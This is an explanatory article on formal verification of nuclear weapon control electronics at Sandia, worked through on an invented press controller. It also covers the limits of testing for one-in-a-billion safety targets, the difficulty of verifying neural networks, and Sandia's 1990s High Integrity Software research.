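# Formal methods in nuclear weapon software and their transfer to neural networks

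## Always/never requirements and machine-checked proof

Formal methods are techniques for describing software or a digital circuit in mathematics and proving that it has a stated property, usually with a computer checking the proof. Engineers use them where even one rare mistake would be intolerable. Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of US nuclear weapons, has applied them to small digital controllers since the 1990s. More recently, researchers have tried them on neural networks, which are programs whose behavior comes from training on data. Researchers have also started using AI systems to write proofs about ordinary code.

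### The electronics and the people who design them

Arming electronics ready the weapon so that its firing system will respond to a signal from the fuze, roughly as defined in the *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014). Fuzing electronics send that signal at the correct point on the way to the target, according to Sandia National Laboratories' 2024 announcement of a new fuze for the Air Force. Firing electronics deliver the electrical energy that sets off the detonators. Use-control electronics let authorized people use the weapon promptly and stop or delay everyone else.

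By its own count in *Nuclear Weapons at Sandia*, Sandia National Laboratories designs more than 6,300 of the 6,500 components in a modern weapon. Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos control the nuclear explosive package, according to Sandia's *Sandia’s unique role in nuclear deterrence*, and separate plants do most of the manufacturing. Sandia spent more than a decade redesigning the arming, fuzing and firing assembly for the W88, a warhead carried by submarines, and a plant in Kansas City shipped the first redesigned assembly in 2021. In Sandia's *With redesigned ‘brains,’ W88 nuclear warhead reaches milestone*, Dolores Sanchez, the senior manager for the work, said the assembly makes sure that the warhead "always works when we want it to and never when we don’t."

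### What "always" and "never" demand

The always/never requirement is that a nuclear weapon must always work when its use is properly authorized and must never produce a nuclear detonation otherwise. It dates from the early Cold War. Sandia National Laboratories' *Always/Never* recounts that US policymakers chose to rely on nuclear weapons and wanted assurance against accidents, equipment failure, human mistakes and malice.

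The "always" and "never" requirements conflict. Each lock that an engineer adds to satisfy "never" is another part that can stick when the weapon has to work. The requirements also call for different kinds of thinking. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's public handbook on nuclear weapons, treats reliability as a matter of what must work and safety as a matter of how things fail. Sandia uses "surety" to cover safety, security, reliability and use control. Usage varies, and according to a footnote in the handbook, the nuclear community has no universally accepted definition of the term.

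The "never" requirement is officially a limit on probability. The U.S. Department of Energy order *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program*, approved in August 2026, sets the current limits. Until the weapon receives the inputs meant to enable it, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per accident. The order also acknowledges that "prevent" implies an absolute assurance "that cannot be guaranteed."

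In formal methods, an always/never requirement has a stricter meaning. It is a property that must hold in every possible run of a system, with no allowed probability of failure. *Formal Verification of High-Consequence Controls*, a 2016 Sandia research poster by Armstrong, Hulette and colleagues, applies this meaning to the logic of digital controls. A digital design can meet the strict requirement while the physical weapon still has a very small probability of going wrong, because fire, for example, can damage the hardware that implements the design.

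### Why testing runs out

Testing supports the "always" half fairly well. According to NTI's *Safe, Secure, Reliable Nuclear Weapons*, a discussion with the former Sandia director Jill Hruby, a common reliability requirement is 0.9 or above. To assess a weapon family, Sandia takes about 13 weapons and removes the nuclear explosive part. If a weapon type failed one time in ten, the chance of 29 successes in a row would be 0.9²⁹, or just under 5 percent, so three batches of 13 without a failure would be enough to support the 0.9 figure at 95 percent confidence.

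The same arithmetic for "never" goes badly. If each test fails independently with probability p, the chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a failure probability of one in a billion at 95 percent confidence, n must be large enough that a device exactly that bad would pass them all no more than 5 percent of the time:

(1 − 10⁻⁹)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 3,000,000,000.

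Showing by testing alone that a weapon meets the official limit would take three billion tests without a failure. Because the limit is per weapon lifetime, each test would have to represent a whole lifetime of storage, handling and transport. Civil nuclear power has less demanding targets. The target for the protection software at the British reactor Sizewell B was one failure in 10,000 demands, and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) estimates that 99 percent confidence in that figure requires between 10,000 and 100,000 tests. Running that many tests is laborious but feasible.

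Running three billion tests would take about 95 years at one per second, but only five weeks on a simulator that runs a thousand per second. The NASA engineers Butler and Finelli account for this difference in speed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the standard treatment of the problem. They consider a system that may fail with probability one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. The expected test time is over a million years if the system reads its inputs ten times a second, as a flight computer does, but 16 days if it takes one input a month and each test lasts a tenth of a second. They add that somebody also has to determine whether each output was correct, which often takes longer than the run. A weapon controller that sits idle for years is arguably closer to the slow case, so the number of tests is not the decisive objection.

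The decisive objection is that the calculation only works if testers draw inputs at random, with the same frequencies that the device will meet in service. Nobody knows how often each input would occur in a plane crash or a lightning strike, and the idea makes no sense for sabotage, because the saboteur picks the input. The assumption can easily fail even for ordinary products. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) deals with self-driving cars that have a clean record in one setting and then move to another. Existing practice often either keeps the whole record or throws it away, and the paper works out a cautious way to count part of it.

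*When Software Bugs Go Nuclear* (Epifanovskaya, 2022) describes the problem in nuclear weapons. Epifanovskaya worked on digital security in the weapons complex before moving to the Institute for Defense Analyses. Weapons used in instrumented flight tests carry sensors that stockpile weapons lack, so their circuits differ. Malicious code that could detect this difference might pass every flight test, just as the WannaCry malware of 2017 checked whether it was running on a test machine and did nothing if it was.

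Butler and Finelli argued against two popular workarounds. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the falling failure rate. For one experimental program, they calculated that finding the last bug alone on the way to the target would take 340,000 years. The other is to have separate teams write several versions and let them vote, which relies on the versions failing independently. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers make similar mistakes. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Showing that coincident failures are rare enough takes as much testing as the original problem did.

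Testing every input isn't feasible either. Epifanovskaya gives the example of a program with four variables that can each take 2³² values. It has 2¹²⁸ input combinations, and testing them at a thousand per second would take 10²⁸ years. Sandia National Laboratories' *Survey of Existing Tools for Formal Verification* (2014) calls testing "mostly ineffective" for safety and security requirements.

### The vocabulary of proof

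A proof can cover infinitely many cases without checking each one. Algebra proves that (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² for all numbers, so there is no need to test individual pairs. Formal methods apply this kind of proof to machines. The example here is an invented controller for an industrial press. A heavy ram comes down on a metal sheet, a guard keeps hands out, and the operator has to push two buttons at once.

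A specification states precisely, in logic or as a state machine, what a system may and may not do. The specification for a machine press might require that the controller drive the ram only while the guard sensor reads shut.

A state machine describes a system as a set of states and rules for how inputs move it between them. The press could be idle, ready, pressing or stopped. One rule takes it from ready to pressing when the operator pushes both buttons, and another takes it from pressing to stopped when the guard opens.

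An invariant is a condition that is true in every state the system can reach, such as "if the press is pressing, the guard sensor reads shut." To prove one, it is usually enough to show that it holds at power-on and that no rule can take the system from a state where it holds to one where it fails. It then holds throughout a run of any length.

Model checking automatically searches all reachable states of a model for one that breaks a stated property. A model checker would start the press at power-on, follow every rule from every state it reached, and either run out of new states or print the steps that led to the ram moving with the guard open. A person could do this by hand for a single press, but ten machines with four states each have over a million combinations. This exponential growth, known as state explosion, is the method's main limit.

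A proof assistant, such as Coq (renamed Rocq in 2025), Isabelle or Lean, is a program that checks every step of a proof. An engineer could use one to prove that the guard property holds on a factory line with any number of presses, which no finite search can do. But a person or, nowadays, an AI system has to come up with the proof.

Refinement means proving that a more abstract design allows every behavior of a detailed one. The abstract model of a press might have a single step, "close". The detailed model opens a valve, waits and reads a sensor, and the refinement proof shows that no sequence of these steps does anything the abstract model could not. Armstrong and colleagues base their method on refinement. The designer starts with a model simple enough that the safety requirement is easy to see, then adds detail in stages towards the hardware, proving at each stage that the requirement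 still holds. Sandia's current tools, the Q Framework, are meant to provide the same kind of chain from requirements to C code.

Refinement in this sense preserves "never" requirements but does little to guarantee "always" requirements. A press that never moves does nothing its specification forbids, so it counts as a valid refinement. Proving that the ram comes down when it should takes a separate argument.

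The poster also helps explain why these methods suit weapon controls. The requirements are stricter than in most industries, but the devices are often simpler, and a small controller with few states is about the best case for a model checker. However, the poster reports research on a method and does not name any weapon component the method was applied to.

Epifanovskaya wants formal methods in all nuclear weapon software and argues that digital weapons cannot meet the one-in-a-billion limit without them. She may be right that they are necessary, but they are not sufficient, because a proof about code does not give a probability for the device. It rules out only errors of logic measured against the specification. It does not rule out failures in the trusted base, which is everything the proof assumes without establishing, such as the proof checker, the hardware and the specification. If the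 guard sensor on the press sticks at "shut," the operator can lose a hand even though the invariant holds. As Butler and Finelli recognized, no experiment can show that formally verified software reaches one in a billion, any more than it can for voting versions. The case for proof therefore has to rest on reasoning about what could still go wrong.

### Neural networks as objects of proof

A neural network is a function made from many copies of one simple calculation. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a camera image. Each unit in the first layer multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With inputs 2 and 3, weights 1 and −1,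 and constant 0, a unit computes 2 − 3 = −1, which ReLU turns into an output of 0. The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next, and the last layer gives the answer, such as a score for whether a hand is in the press.

A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights. It starts from random values and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the errors on a set of examples. Once training stops and the weights are fixed, the network is as definite a mathematical object as the press controller, and anyone with the file can read every number in it. But the network is a learned component, meaning that its behavior comes from the training data, and it contains no written rule that corresponds to "stop if there is a hand."

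Each ReLU in a neural network either passes its input through or outputs zero. Once you fix which ones do which, the whole network reduces to a single weighted sum, which is easy to prove things about. But 100 ReLUs allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ such patterns, about 10³⁰, so state explosion is a problem here too.

The specification is probably the harder part. In a chapter of the collection *On the Horizon* (Ahmed, Badu and colleagues, 2025), MIT doctoral student Andrew Fishberg writes that traditional engineers study a problem before designing for it, while modern AI developers often collect data in bulk, apply a general learning method and get results they cannot fully explain. He argues that nuclear command and control needs guarantees about the worst case, not just good average performance. In the press example, a single bit records whether the guard sensor reads shut, but there is no known way to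 define "there is a hand in the picture" in terms of pixel values. An engineer who had such a definition could write it into the controller and would not need the network.

Simpler forms of AI are already in use in parts of US nuclear command and control, including early-warning sensors, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*. Those systems are separate from the electronics inside a warhead, and much larger. Sandia developed its methods for small devices whose requirements an engineer could write down and whose state space a tool could handle. It remains an open question which parts of that practice carry over to a learned component, which has no written rules behind its behavior and may have no formula for the property that matters.

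## Checking a small controller in every state

The invented press controller is small enough for an engineer to check completely, even by hand. It has only a few requirements, but its first design contains three mistakes.

### The rules of the press

The controller works in ticks, which are short intervals of fixed length. At each tick it reads three true-or-false inputs: L and R for the left and right buttons, and G for "guard closed". Its state consists of a mode (Idle, Wait, Press or Fault) and a counter that runs from 0 to 3. Wait means that the operator has pressed one button but not yet the other. The counter limits how long the controller can stay in Wait, so a taped-down button soon locks the press.

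| Mode | Inputs | Next mode |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | no button | Idle |
| Idle | one button | Wait |
| Idle | both buttons, guard closed | Press |
| Idle | both buttons, guard open | Fault |
| Wait | one button, counter below 3 | Wait, counter goes up by 1 |
| Wait | one button, counter at 3 | Fault |
| Wait | both buttons, guard closed | Press |
| Wait | both buttons, guard open | Fault |
| Press | guard open | Fault |
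| Press | guard closed, at least one button released | Idle |
| Press | guard closed, both buttons | Press |
| Fault | no button | Idle |
| Fault | at least one button | Fault |

The controller starts in Idle with the counter at 0. Leaving Wait resets the counter, and the only other rule that changes it is the one that counts up. In this first design, the ram drives whenever the mode is Press.

Four modes and four counter values give 16 nominal states. Nine of them never occur unless damaged hardware flips a bit, because the counter is always 0 outside Wait. That leaves 7 reachable states: Idle, Press, Fault, and Wait with the counter at 0, 1, 2 or 3. The three inputs have 8 combinations, so the rules must cover 7 × 8 = 56 pairs of a state and an input combination.

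### Eight missing cases

The rules define only 48 of the pairs. They don't cover an operator who presses one button and then lets go. Wait with no button pressed has four possible counter values and two guard positions, so 8 pairs are undefined.

A completeness check finds this without running the machine. For each mode in the table, every possible input must make at least one of the mode's conditions true. The conditions for Wait are "exactly one button", "both buttons and G" and "both buttons and not G". Joined by "or", they reduce to L ∨ R (L or R), which is false when the operator presses neither button.

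People are bad at spotting this kind of gap. *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications* (Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw, 1996) describes running a checker on the requirements for the flight software of the A-7, a Navy attack aircraft. Two teams had already reviewed the document. The tool flagged 19 errors in 36 tables. Of these, 17 were real, and all of the real errors were missing cases. In nine of them, the table ignored the third possible value of one variable. Heitmeyer and colleagues' explanation is that a reviewer can see two overlapping conditions in the table itself, but needs to know every value a variable can take to see that one is missing. All the checks together took about four minutes on a 1990s workstation.

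Some notations hide such gaps by filling them in. In the A-7 tables that govern changes of mode, any omitted event means "no change". Sandia's statecharts, a graphical notation for state machines, work similarly. *Tools for Simple Yet Very High Consequence Controls* (Armstrong, Hulette and colleagues, 2017) describes a version in which each state gets an automatic "stay here" transition for all inputs that no other arrow covers. With that convention, the press would have no undefined pairs. If an operator tapped one button and walked away, the press would stay in Wait indefinitely, and the next operator would find the counter already started. This isn't dangerous, since the ram still needs both buttons, but nobody chose it. A completeness check is therefore useful only if it runs before the default fills the gaps.

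The repair here is to send all 8 pairs to Idle.

### Searching every reachable state

With the rules complete, a short program can check a property in every state the press can reach:

```
seen  = {start}
queue = [start]
while queue is not empty:
    s = take the first state from queue
    for each input i:
        if the property fails for (s, i):
            print the path from start to s, then i, and stop
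        t = next state from s on input i
        if t is not in seen:
            add t to seen and to the end of queue
            record that s and i led to t
report that the property holds
```

This is an ordinary graph search, and any algorithm that visits every node of a graph will work (Tripakis, 2019, *Verification, Reachability*). Starting from Idle, the search first finds Press, Fault, and Wait with the counter at 0. It then finds the other three Wait states one after another, and after 56 lookups there are no new states left to find. The result is a proof, because a run that reached an unseen state would have to step there from a seen one, and the program has already tried every input in every seen state. The search visits states in order of their distance from Idle, so the first failure it prints is as short as possible.

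Properties need a precise language too. Temporal logic adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. The symbol □ means "at every tick from now on" (many tools write it as G, which stands for the guard here), ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". In this notation, "never in Press with the guard open" is

□ ¬(mode = Press ∧ ¬G).

The property fails, and the counterexample is two steps long:

| Tick | Mode | L | R | G |
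|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Idle | true | true | true |
| 2 | Press | true | true | false |

The operator presses both buttons at tick 1 with the guard closed, and the guard opens at tick 2. The mode at tick 2 depends on the inputs at tick 1, so the controller is in Press. It goes to Fault at tick 3, after the ram has driven for one tick with the guard open. Rewriting the table would not help, because the mode always lags the inputs by a tick, so any controller that enters Press has this problem.

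What works is to change the output. The repaired controller drives the ram only when the mode is Press and G is true at that same tick:

drive = (mode = Press) ∧ G.

The property becomes □(drive → G), where → means "implies". It holds in all 56 pairs because it follows directly from the definition of "drive". The original property was about the controller's internal mode, which cannot by itself injure anyone.

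Real control systems have the same fault. *Examples of I&C design issues found with model checking* (Pakonen) collects simplified versions of instrumentation and control (I&C) errors found in industrial projects with the model checker NuSMV. In one system, a one-cycle delay in a feedback loop let two mutually exclusive modes both stay on. Another system let an operator disconnect one of several redundant channels for maintenance and was meant to block the others from being disconnected. But if operators turned several switches in the same cycle, the blocking signals arrived one cycle late and all those channels disconnected. A tester would have to think of turning several switches in the same cycle to find this error, while an exhaustive search includes that case automatically.

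The repair still leaves some delay. G is a sensor reading, so if the guard opens between ticks, the controller doesn't detect it until the next one. *A Mechanical Press Controller* (2008), a textbook chapter that designs a more realistic press, uses separate variables for a button's physical position and for what the controller has registered, because the first always changes before the second. In the invented press, the ram also drives for one tick after the operator lets go of a button. Whether that matters depends on the distance from the buttons to the ram. The US workplace safety rule, OSHA's *Mechanical power presses*, calculates the minimum distance by multiplying an assumed hand speed of 63 inches per second by the time the press takes to stop. A tick of ten milliseconds would add 0.63 inches. The state machine doesn't model distance, so someone has to make that part of the safety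 argument separately.

### After a fault

The next requirement is that after a fault the press never drives until the operator has released both buttons. It concerns a stretch of time, and temporal logic has an operator for that. "A W B" means that A is true at every tick before the first one at which B is true, or forever if B never becomes true. The requirement is

□(mode = Fault → (¬drive W (¬L ∧ ¬R))).

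The search program looks at one tick at a time, so it can't check this directly. The usual method is to add a bit to the model that turns on when a fault occurs and off when the operator has released both buttons. The program then checks that the ram never drives while the bit is on. In the press, the bit is on exactly when the mode is Fault, so there are still 7 states to visit. The property holds because the ram does not drive in Fault and the only two inputs that lead out of Fault have both buttons released.

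A stricter version does not hold. OSHA requires the operator to release all hand controls before an interrupted stroke can resume, and letting go of one button counts as an interruption. Suppose the operator holds both buttons, releases the right one for a tick and presses it again. The controller goes from Press to Idle and back to Press while the left button stays down. The design would comply if releasing a button in Press led to Fault instead of Idle. A search for violations of the original two properties would not have found this sequence, because it violates neither.

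All these are "never" properties. One "always" property to check is that the controller cannot get stuck, as two of the systems that Pakonen describes did. If the operator keeps both hands off the buttons for two ticks, the press should be back in Idle, and it is from all 7 states. The slowest case is Press with the guard open, which goes through Fault. With the automatic "stay here" rule, this check would have failed in Wait and so exposed the missing cases after all.

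### Ten presses

Ten of these controllers, treated as one machine, have 7¹⁰ = 282,475,249 states, because each can be in any of its 7 states regardless of the others. This rapid growth is called state explosion. A modern computer can easily store the states in about a gigabyte, but the simple search must also try every input in every state. Each controller multiplies the number of state-input pairs by 56, which gives 56¹⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁷, for all ten. At a billion lookups per second, the search would take almost ten years.

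Faster hardware would extend the search only slightly. *Evaluating Massively Parallel Algorithms for DFA Minimisation, Equivalence Checking and Inclusion Checking* (2025) describes a search on graphics processors, in which many threads share one table of visited states, and cites speedups of hundreds of times over ordinary processors. A speedup of that size would let the search cover one more press, but not two.

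Symbolic model checking describes sets of states with formulas instead of listing the states, and calculates with the formulas to apply the rules to a whole set at once. The 7 reachable states of one press are exactly those that satisfy the formula "the mode is Wait or the counter is 0". For ten presses, ten copies of the formula joined by "and" describe all 282 million. The formulas are traditionally stored as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), graphs that branch on one bit at a time and share any identical parts. With two bits for the mode and two for the counter, one press needs 4 branching nodes. Ten presses need 40, provided the diagram branches on all of one press's bits before those of the next. In *Symbolic Model Checking*, Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992) used BDDs to verify models with more than 10²⁰ states, when programs that listed states one by one could handle about 10⁸.

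Burch and colleagues cautioned that BDDs do not always prevent state explosion. They work when the set of states has a regular structure, but even then a poor ordering of the bits can make the diagram too large. The size of the diagram is the limiting factor, and the experiments in *Symbolic Model Checking in External Memory* (2025) go up to 2²⁵ nodes, or about 34 million. Sandia ran into the limit early. Hu's 2011 poster, *Exploring Formal Verification Methodology for FPGA-based Digital Systems*, reports on prototype models from an early-career research project on programmable chips. NuSMV ran into state explosion on a small memory. Hu's chart goes up to 38 words of 16 bits, which can hold 2⁶⁰⁸ different contents, or about 10¹⁸³. A circuit for AES, the standard encryption algorithm, was too complex to model efficiently. Hu concluded that Sandia needed to combine model checking with theorem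 proving. The poster does not connect the models to any weapon component.

### Induction

Induction, the way of proving an invariant from the starting state and the rules alone, avoids the search altogether. A proof of a property P needs one more condition, that the invariant Inv implies P. Fan, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-IC3*, write the three conditions as

Init ⇒ Inv,  Inv ∧ T ⇒ Inv′,  Inv ⇒ P.

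Init describes the starting state, T describes the rules for one tick, and Inv′ is the invariant one tick later. The check doesn't require knowing which states are reachable.

The search confirms that the counter is 0 whenever the mode is Press, but induction can't prove this claim when the claim itself is used as the invariant. The claim holds in Idle with the counter at 2, because the mode isn't Press. If the operator then presses both buttons with the guard closed, the controller moves to Press with the counter still at 2, which breaks the claim. The controller can never be in Idle with the counter at 2, but the induction step has to cover every state in which the claim holds, reachable or not. In *CIll*, Su, Bu and colleagues (2026) call such a state a counterexample to induction. *Combining k-Induction with Continuously-Refined Invariants* (2015) gives the equivalent for ordinary programs,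 where a loop counter may only ever be positive but induction tries the negative values as well.

The solution is to prove the stronger claim that the counter is 0 in every mode except Wait. Every tick preserves this claim, and it implies the original one. Using k-induction, which assumes that the original claim has held for k ticks in a row instead of one, would not help here. In the counterexample, the controller can stay in the unreachable state of Idle with its counter at 2 for as long as nobody presses a button, so the same counterexample works for every k.

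Once the invariant is right, the proof for one press also covers ten, or ten thousand, because each rule changes only one press. Induction can also handle infinitely many states. *A Mechanical Press Controller* has one counter for button presses and another for the controller's reactions, with no upper limit on either. The aim is to prove that reactions never outnumber button presses. The first attempt fails at the step where the controller reacts, because nothing rules out the two counts already being equal. The failure suggests adding the fact that reactions must be strictly fewer than button presses if the button is down and the controller has not yet reacted. Adding this fact makes the proof succeed.

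In general, finding the missing fact is the hard part. IC3, a leading algorithm for hardware, does this automatically by taking counterexamples to induction one at a time, showing that each is unreachable within some number of steps, and generalizing from it. It often works on single bits, which can make a simple fact very long to state. Su and colleagues give a small circuit whose proof needs only the fact that r1 + r2 = r3 + r4. Without auxiliary variables, the number of clauses needed to write that equation in IC3's bit-level form grows exponentially with the width of the numbers. In the 2025 hardware model checking competition, 46 problems remained unsolved.

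Language models are good at guessing such equations from a design's source code. In *Agentic-IC3*, an AI agent proposes facts and a conventional solver checks them before they enter the proof, so a bad guess wastes time but can't produce a false proof. The system solved 10 of 14 hardware problems within an hour each, including four that none of three other conventional or learning-based tools could solve.

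### Abstraction

An engineer can also leave out detail. Suppose the model of the press has no counter, and one button in Wait may unpredictably lead either to Wait or to Fault. Each press now has 4 states instead of 7, which cuts the total for ten presses by a factor of about 270. The real controller is a refinement of this model, so if the simplified press never drives with the guard open, neither does the real one. The same holds for the requirement about faults.

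A property proved for the simplified controller also holds for the real one, but a violation in the simplified controller may not occur in the real one. The real controller goes to Fault after five consecutive ticks with one button pressed, while the simplified one might stay in Wait forever. A model checker would report that as a violation, and the engineer would have to recognize it as an artifact of the simplification and put the counter back. Choosing what to leave out takes some skill. Wayne, in *Specification Refinement*, gives the rule of thumb that the difficulty of writing and verifying a specification grows exponentially with its length, which is why most specifications describe either a large system coarsely or a small one in detail.

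### Two preconditions

Exhaustive verification requires a state space that a tool can cover and a specification that defines, for every state and input, what the machine does and whether that is acceptable. Neural networks make both requirements hard to meet.

Induction relaxes the first. It uses an argument about a single tick instead of visiting every state, so it works with unlimited counters and any number of presses. It does nothing for the second, and can conceal the problem. In the original table, Wait with no button pressed had no next state. The induction step requires every next state to satisfy the invariant, which is automatically true when there is no next state. A proof that the ram never drives with the guard open would therefore have succeeded with all 8 holes still in the rules, leaving the programmer to decide what the press does when the operator lets go.

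## The High Integrity Software program at Sandia in the 1990s

The eight cases missing from the press's rules were a mistake in the requirements, not in the code. Such mistakes were a main concern of High Integrity Software, a research program that Sandia started in 1995. Larry Dalton managed Sandia's Command and Control Software Department and had spent much of his 19 years at Sandia on nuclear weapons and their control systems. He and the computer scientist Marie-Elena Kidd presented the program at a public conference in 1997. Their slides, in the Software Quality Assurance Subcommittee's *The Fourth Triennial Software Quality Forum* (1997), cite evidence that about half of software defects originate in the requirements.

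### A plan for ten years

The program aimed at "quantifiable confidence" that a system is safe, secure and under control. Dalton and Kidd argued that existing ways of evaluating software did not provide this. *A review of research and methods for producing high-consequence software*, a 1994 Sandia paper, covers everyday techniques such as fault trees, interlocks and watchdogs, as well as research on formal methods, the cleanroom process and reliability models. In the cleanroom process, programmers check code by reasoning about it instead of debugging it, and testers then run random inputs that imitate normal use. Reliability models estimate future failure rates from past failures. The paper's public summary mentions limitations without listing them. One limitation that follows from Butler and Finelli's arithmetic is that neither random tests nor extrapolated failure rates can support a figure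 like one in a billion.

At the 1997 conference, the consultant Capers Jones rated correctness proofs as good at removing errors from code but poor at removing them from requirements and designs. If half of all defects originate in the requirements, proving that the code meets those requirements leaves most of that half in place.

*A strategic surety roadmap for high consequence software* (Pollock and Dalton, 1996) set out the research the program planned for the coming decade. Later that year, Guylaine Pollock, a Sandia computer scientist, described its two main tracks in more detail in *Achieving strategic surety for high consequence software*. "Correctness by Design" was to produce methods and tools for turning requirements into executable code through steps that each preserve correctness. One of its projects animated software's behavior so that people could see whether it met the requirements.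 "System Immunology" was to put detectors inside running software to catch faults and bring the system to a safe state.

The immunology track also included a small electromechanical device to keep critical signals disconnected when something fails. The program was devoted partly to proof, but its researchers did not expect proof to be enough. Dalton and Kidd justified the device by saying that nobody can be absolutely certain a computer-based system will never reach a disastrous state.

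The problem was still unsolved when the roadmap's decade ended around 2006. *The Digital Assurance for High Consequence Systems (DAHCS) Mission Campaign Whitepaper* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2024) describes a new seven-year, $45 million research effort to ensure that digital technology does not weaken the country's high-consequence systems.

### A chain of models

The most detailed public account of the correctness work is by two brothers, Alexander and Vladimir Yakhnis, who worked at Sandia in 1995 and 1996. *Reliable Software Systems via Chains of Object Models with Provably Correct Behavior* (Yakhnis and Yakhnis, 1996) describes a method that starts from a black-box model, which shows only how the system interacts with its surroundings. The customer watches simulations of the model and points out unwanted or missing behavior. The developers then add requirements and build a more detailed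 model, repeating this until the model is detailed enough for a tool to generate code from it.

Each level of the chain has four parts:

- a model M, which is a state machine
- a map h from M to the previous, less detailed model
- a set R of informal requirements that are new at this level
- a formal requirement S

In the press example, M could be the full controller and the previous model could be the simplified one without a counter. The map h would then erase the counter, turning "Wait with the counter at 2" into "Wait".

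A run is one possible history of the system, which may go on forever. Let S(r) mean that the run r meets the requirement S, and let S′ be the formal requirement of the previous level. Yakhnis and Yakhnis's rule for linking two levels is that every run of M must obey

S(r) ⇔ R(r) ∧ S′(h(r)),

where ⇔ means "exactly when".

S therefore combines the new requirements with all the earlier ones. At the last level, the developers must also prove that every run of the model satisfies S. Yakhnis and Yakhnis's lemma is that every run of the last model then satisfies all the informal requirements collected across the levels.

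The proof is short. Any run of the last model satisfies S, so by the rule it satisfies the newest requirements, and its image under h satisfies S′. Applying the rule to that image gives the next set of requirements, and so on up to the black-box model. The lemma is close to true by definition, but it is useful in practice because it gives a certifying agency a list of things to check.

Ordinary refinement accepts a press that never moves. The chain can reject such a press because S is about whole runs, so it can require that the ram eventually comes down. At least one run of each model must also satisfy S, which catches requirements that contradict each other.

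The maps are a weak point because an early requirement applies to the image of a run, not directly to the run. If h mapped a state with a moving ram to "Idle", the lemma would still hold, but the press could still crush a hand. Someone therefore has to check that each map preserves the meaning of the states and that the formal requirements match the informal ones.

### The production cell

Yakhnis and Yakhnis tried the method on a controller for a metal-processing plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, which several research teams had already used as a test case. In the plant, six devices pass metal plates around a circle. The example covers only two of these devices, a feed belt and a turntable, handling a single plate. The turntable must be level with the belt to receive the plate.

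| Level | What the new requirements add | States | Bad runs still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plates may move between devices; any error stops everything | 3 | Deadlock and error |
| 2 | The belt is sending or not, and the table is level or turned; sending to a turned table is an error | 4 | Deadlock and error |
| 3 | Stopping the belt or turning the table during a transfer is an error; the table counts as loaded only after a sensor detects the end of the transfer | 7 | Error |
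| 4 | Nothing new; the model adds a controller for each device | Not given | None |

"Deadlock" here means that plates permanently stop moving while some device stays busy. At level 2, for example, the table could keep turning back and forth while the belt never sends anything. Both states in which the belt is idle map to "no plate transmission" at level 1. The third model adds states that mark the end of a transfer, and Yakhnis and Yakhnis report that it cannot deadlock.

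The fourth model removes the errors. It consists of four communicating state machines: the belt, the table and a controller for each. The controllers follow a strategy (in game theory, a rule for choosing the next move) that keeps the system out of the error state. By the lemma, this model meets all the requirements.

The paper describes the fourth model but does not show it, so readers cannot check the step that matters most for safety. It also contains no generated code. It demonstrates only the first three levels of a chain, for a third of the devices. The largest model it shows has seven states, the same number as the reachable part of the press. The example is too small to show whether the method would scale.

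### Sensors that give no reading

The same paper deals with operations that sometimes have no result, such as dividing by zero or reading a dead sensor. Its main example is a nuclear reactor that must shut down if either of two sensors measures a neutron density above a critical value. With m and n for the two readings, the condition is

m > crit ∨ n > crit.

If the first sensor is dead, "m > crit" is neither true nor false, and ordinary logic has no third option. Logicians have extended "or" to cover such cases in several ways. One version works from left to right and gets stuck on a missing first value. A symmetric version needs only one side to be true:

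| First sensor above the limit? | Second sensor above the limit? | Left-to-right "or" | Symmetric "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no reading | true | true |
| no reading | yes | undefined | true |
| no reading | no | undefined | undefined |
| no reading | no reading | undefined | undefined |

The reactor needs the symmetric version, because otherwise a dead first sensor could block a shutdown that the second one calls for. Other parts of a system may need other versions, so Yakhnis and Yakhnis give a general way to translate them all into ordinary true-or-false logic. For each operation, they write a formula that is true when the operation has a result, even if some of its inputs are missing. If d₁ and d₂ mean that the first and second sensors have delivered a reading, the formula for the shutdown condition works out as

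(d₁ ∧ d₂) ∨ (d₁ ∧ m > crit) ∨ (d₂ ∧ n > crit).

In words, the condition has a definite value if both sensors respond, or if either responds with a reading above the limit. A standard theorem prover can work with this formula, which makes it possible to prove that the reactor shuts down whenever at least one working sensor reads too high.

If one sensor has failed and the other reads low, the condition is undefined, and the designer has to decide what the reactor should do. If both sensors fail, nothing can be proved. Yakhnis and Yakhnis therefore want certification to combine the proof with separate evidence that the sensors are reliable.

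The translation also helps with ordinary code. Suppose a program sets n to 101 and a requirement then refers to entry n of a 100-entry array. The usual proof rule turns this into an unanswerable question about the 101st entry, so an automatic checker would give no verdict. Under Yakhnis and Yakhnis's definition, the claim that the program meets the requirement is false.

The first Ariane 5 rocket failed about 37 seconds into its flight, eighteen days after the date on their paper. The rocket's guidance software had tried to convert a number that was too large for a 16-bit result, another case of an operation without a valid answer. Dalton and Kidd used the accident in their 1997 talk to argue for the program.

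Yakhnis and Yakhnis planned to build a prototype checker with their colleague Victor Winter. It would combine TAMPR, a program that rewrites formulas, with OTTER, an automatic theorem prover. Both brothers had left Sandia by the time of the 1997 conference. Under "current progress", their slides in the Software Quality Assurance Subcommittee proceedings list papers about the approach but no results from a working tool.

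### Deriving programs by transformation

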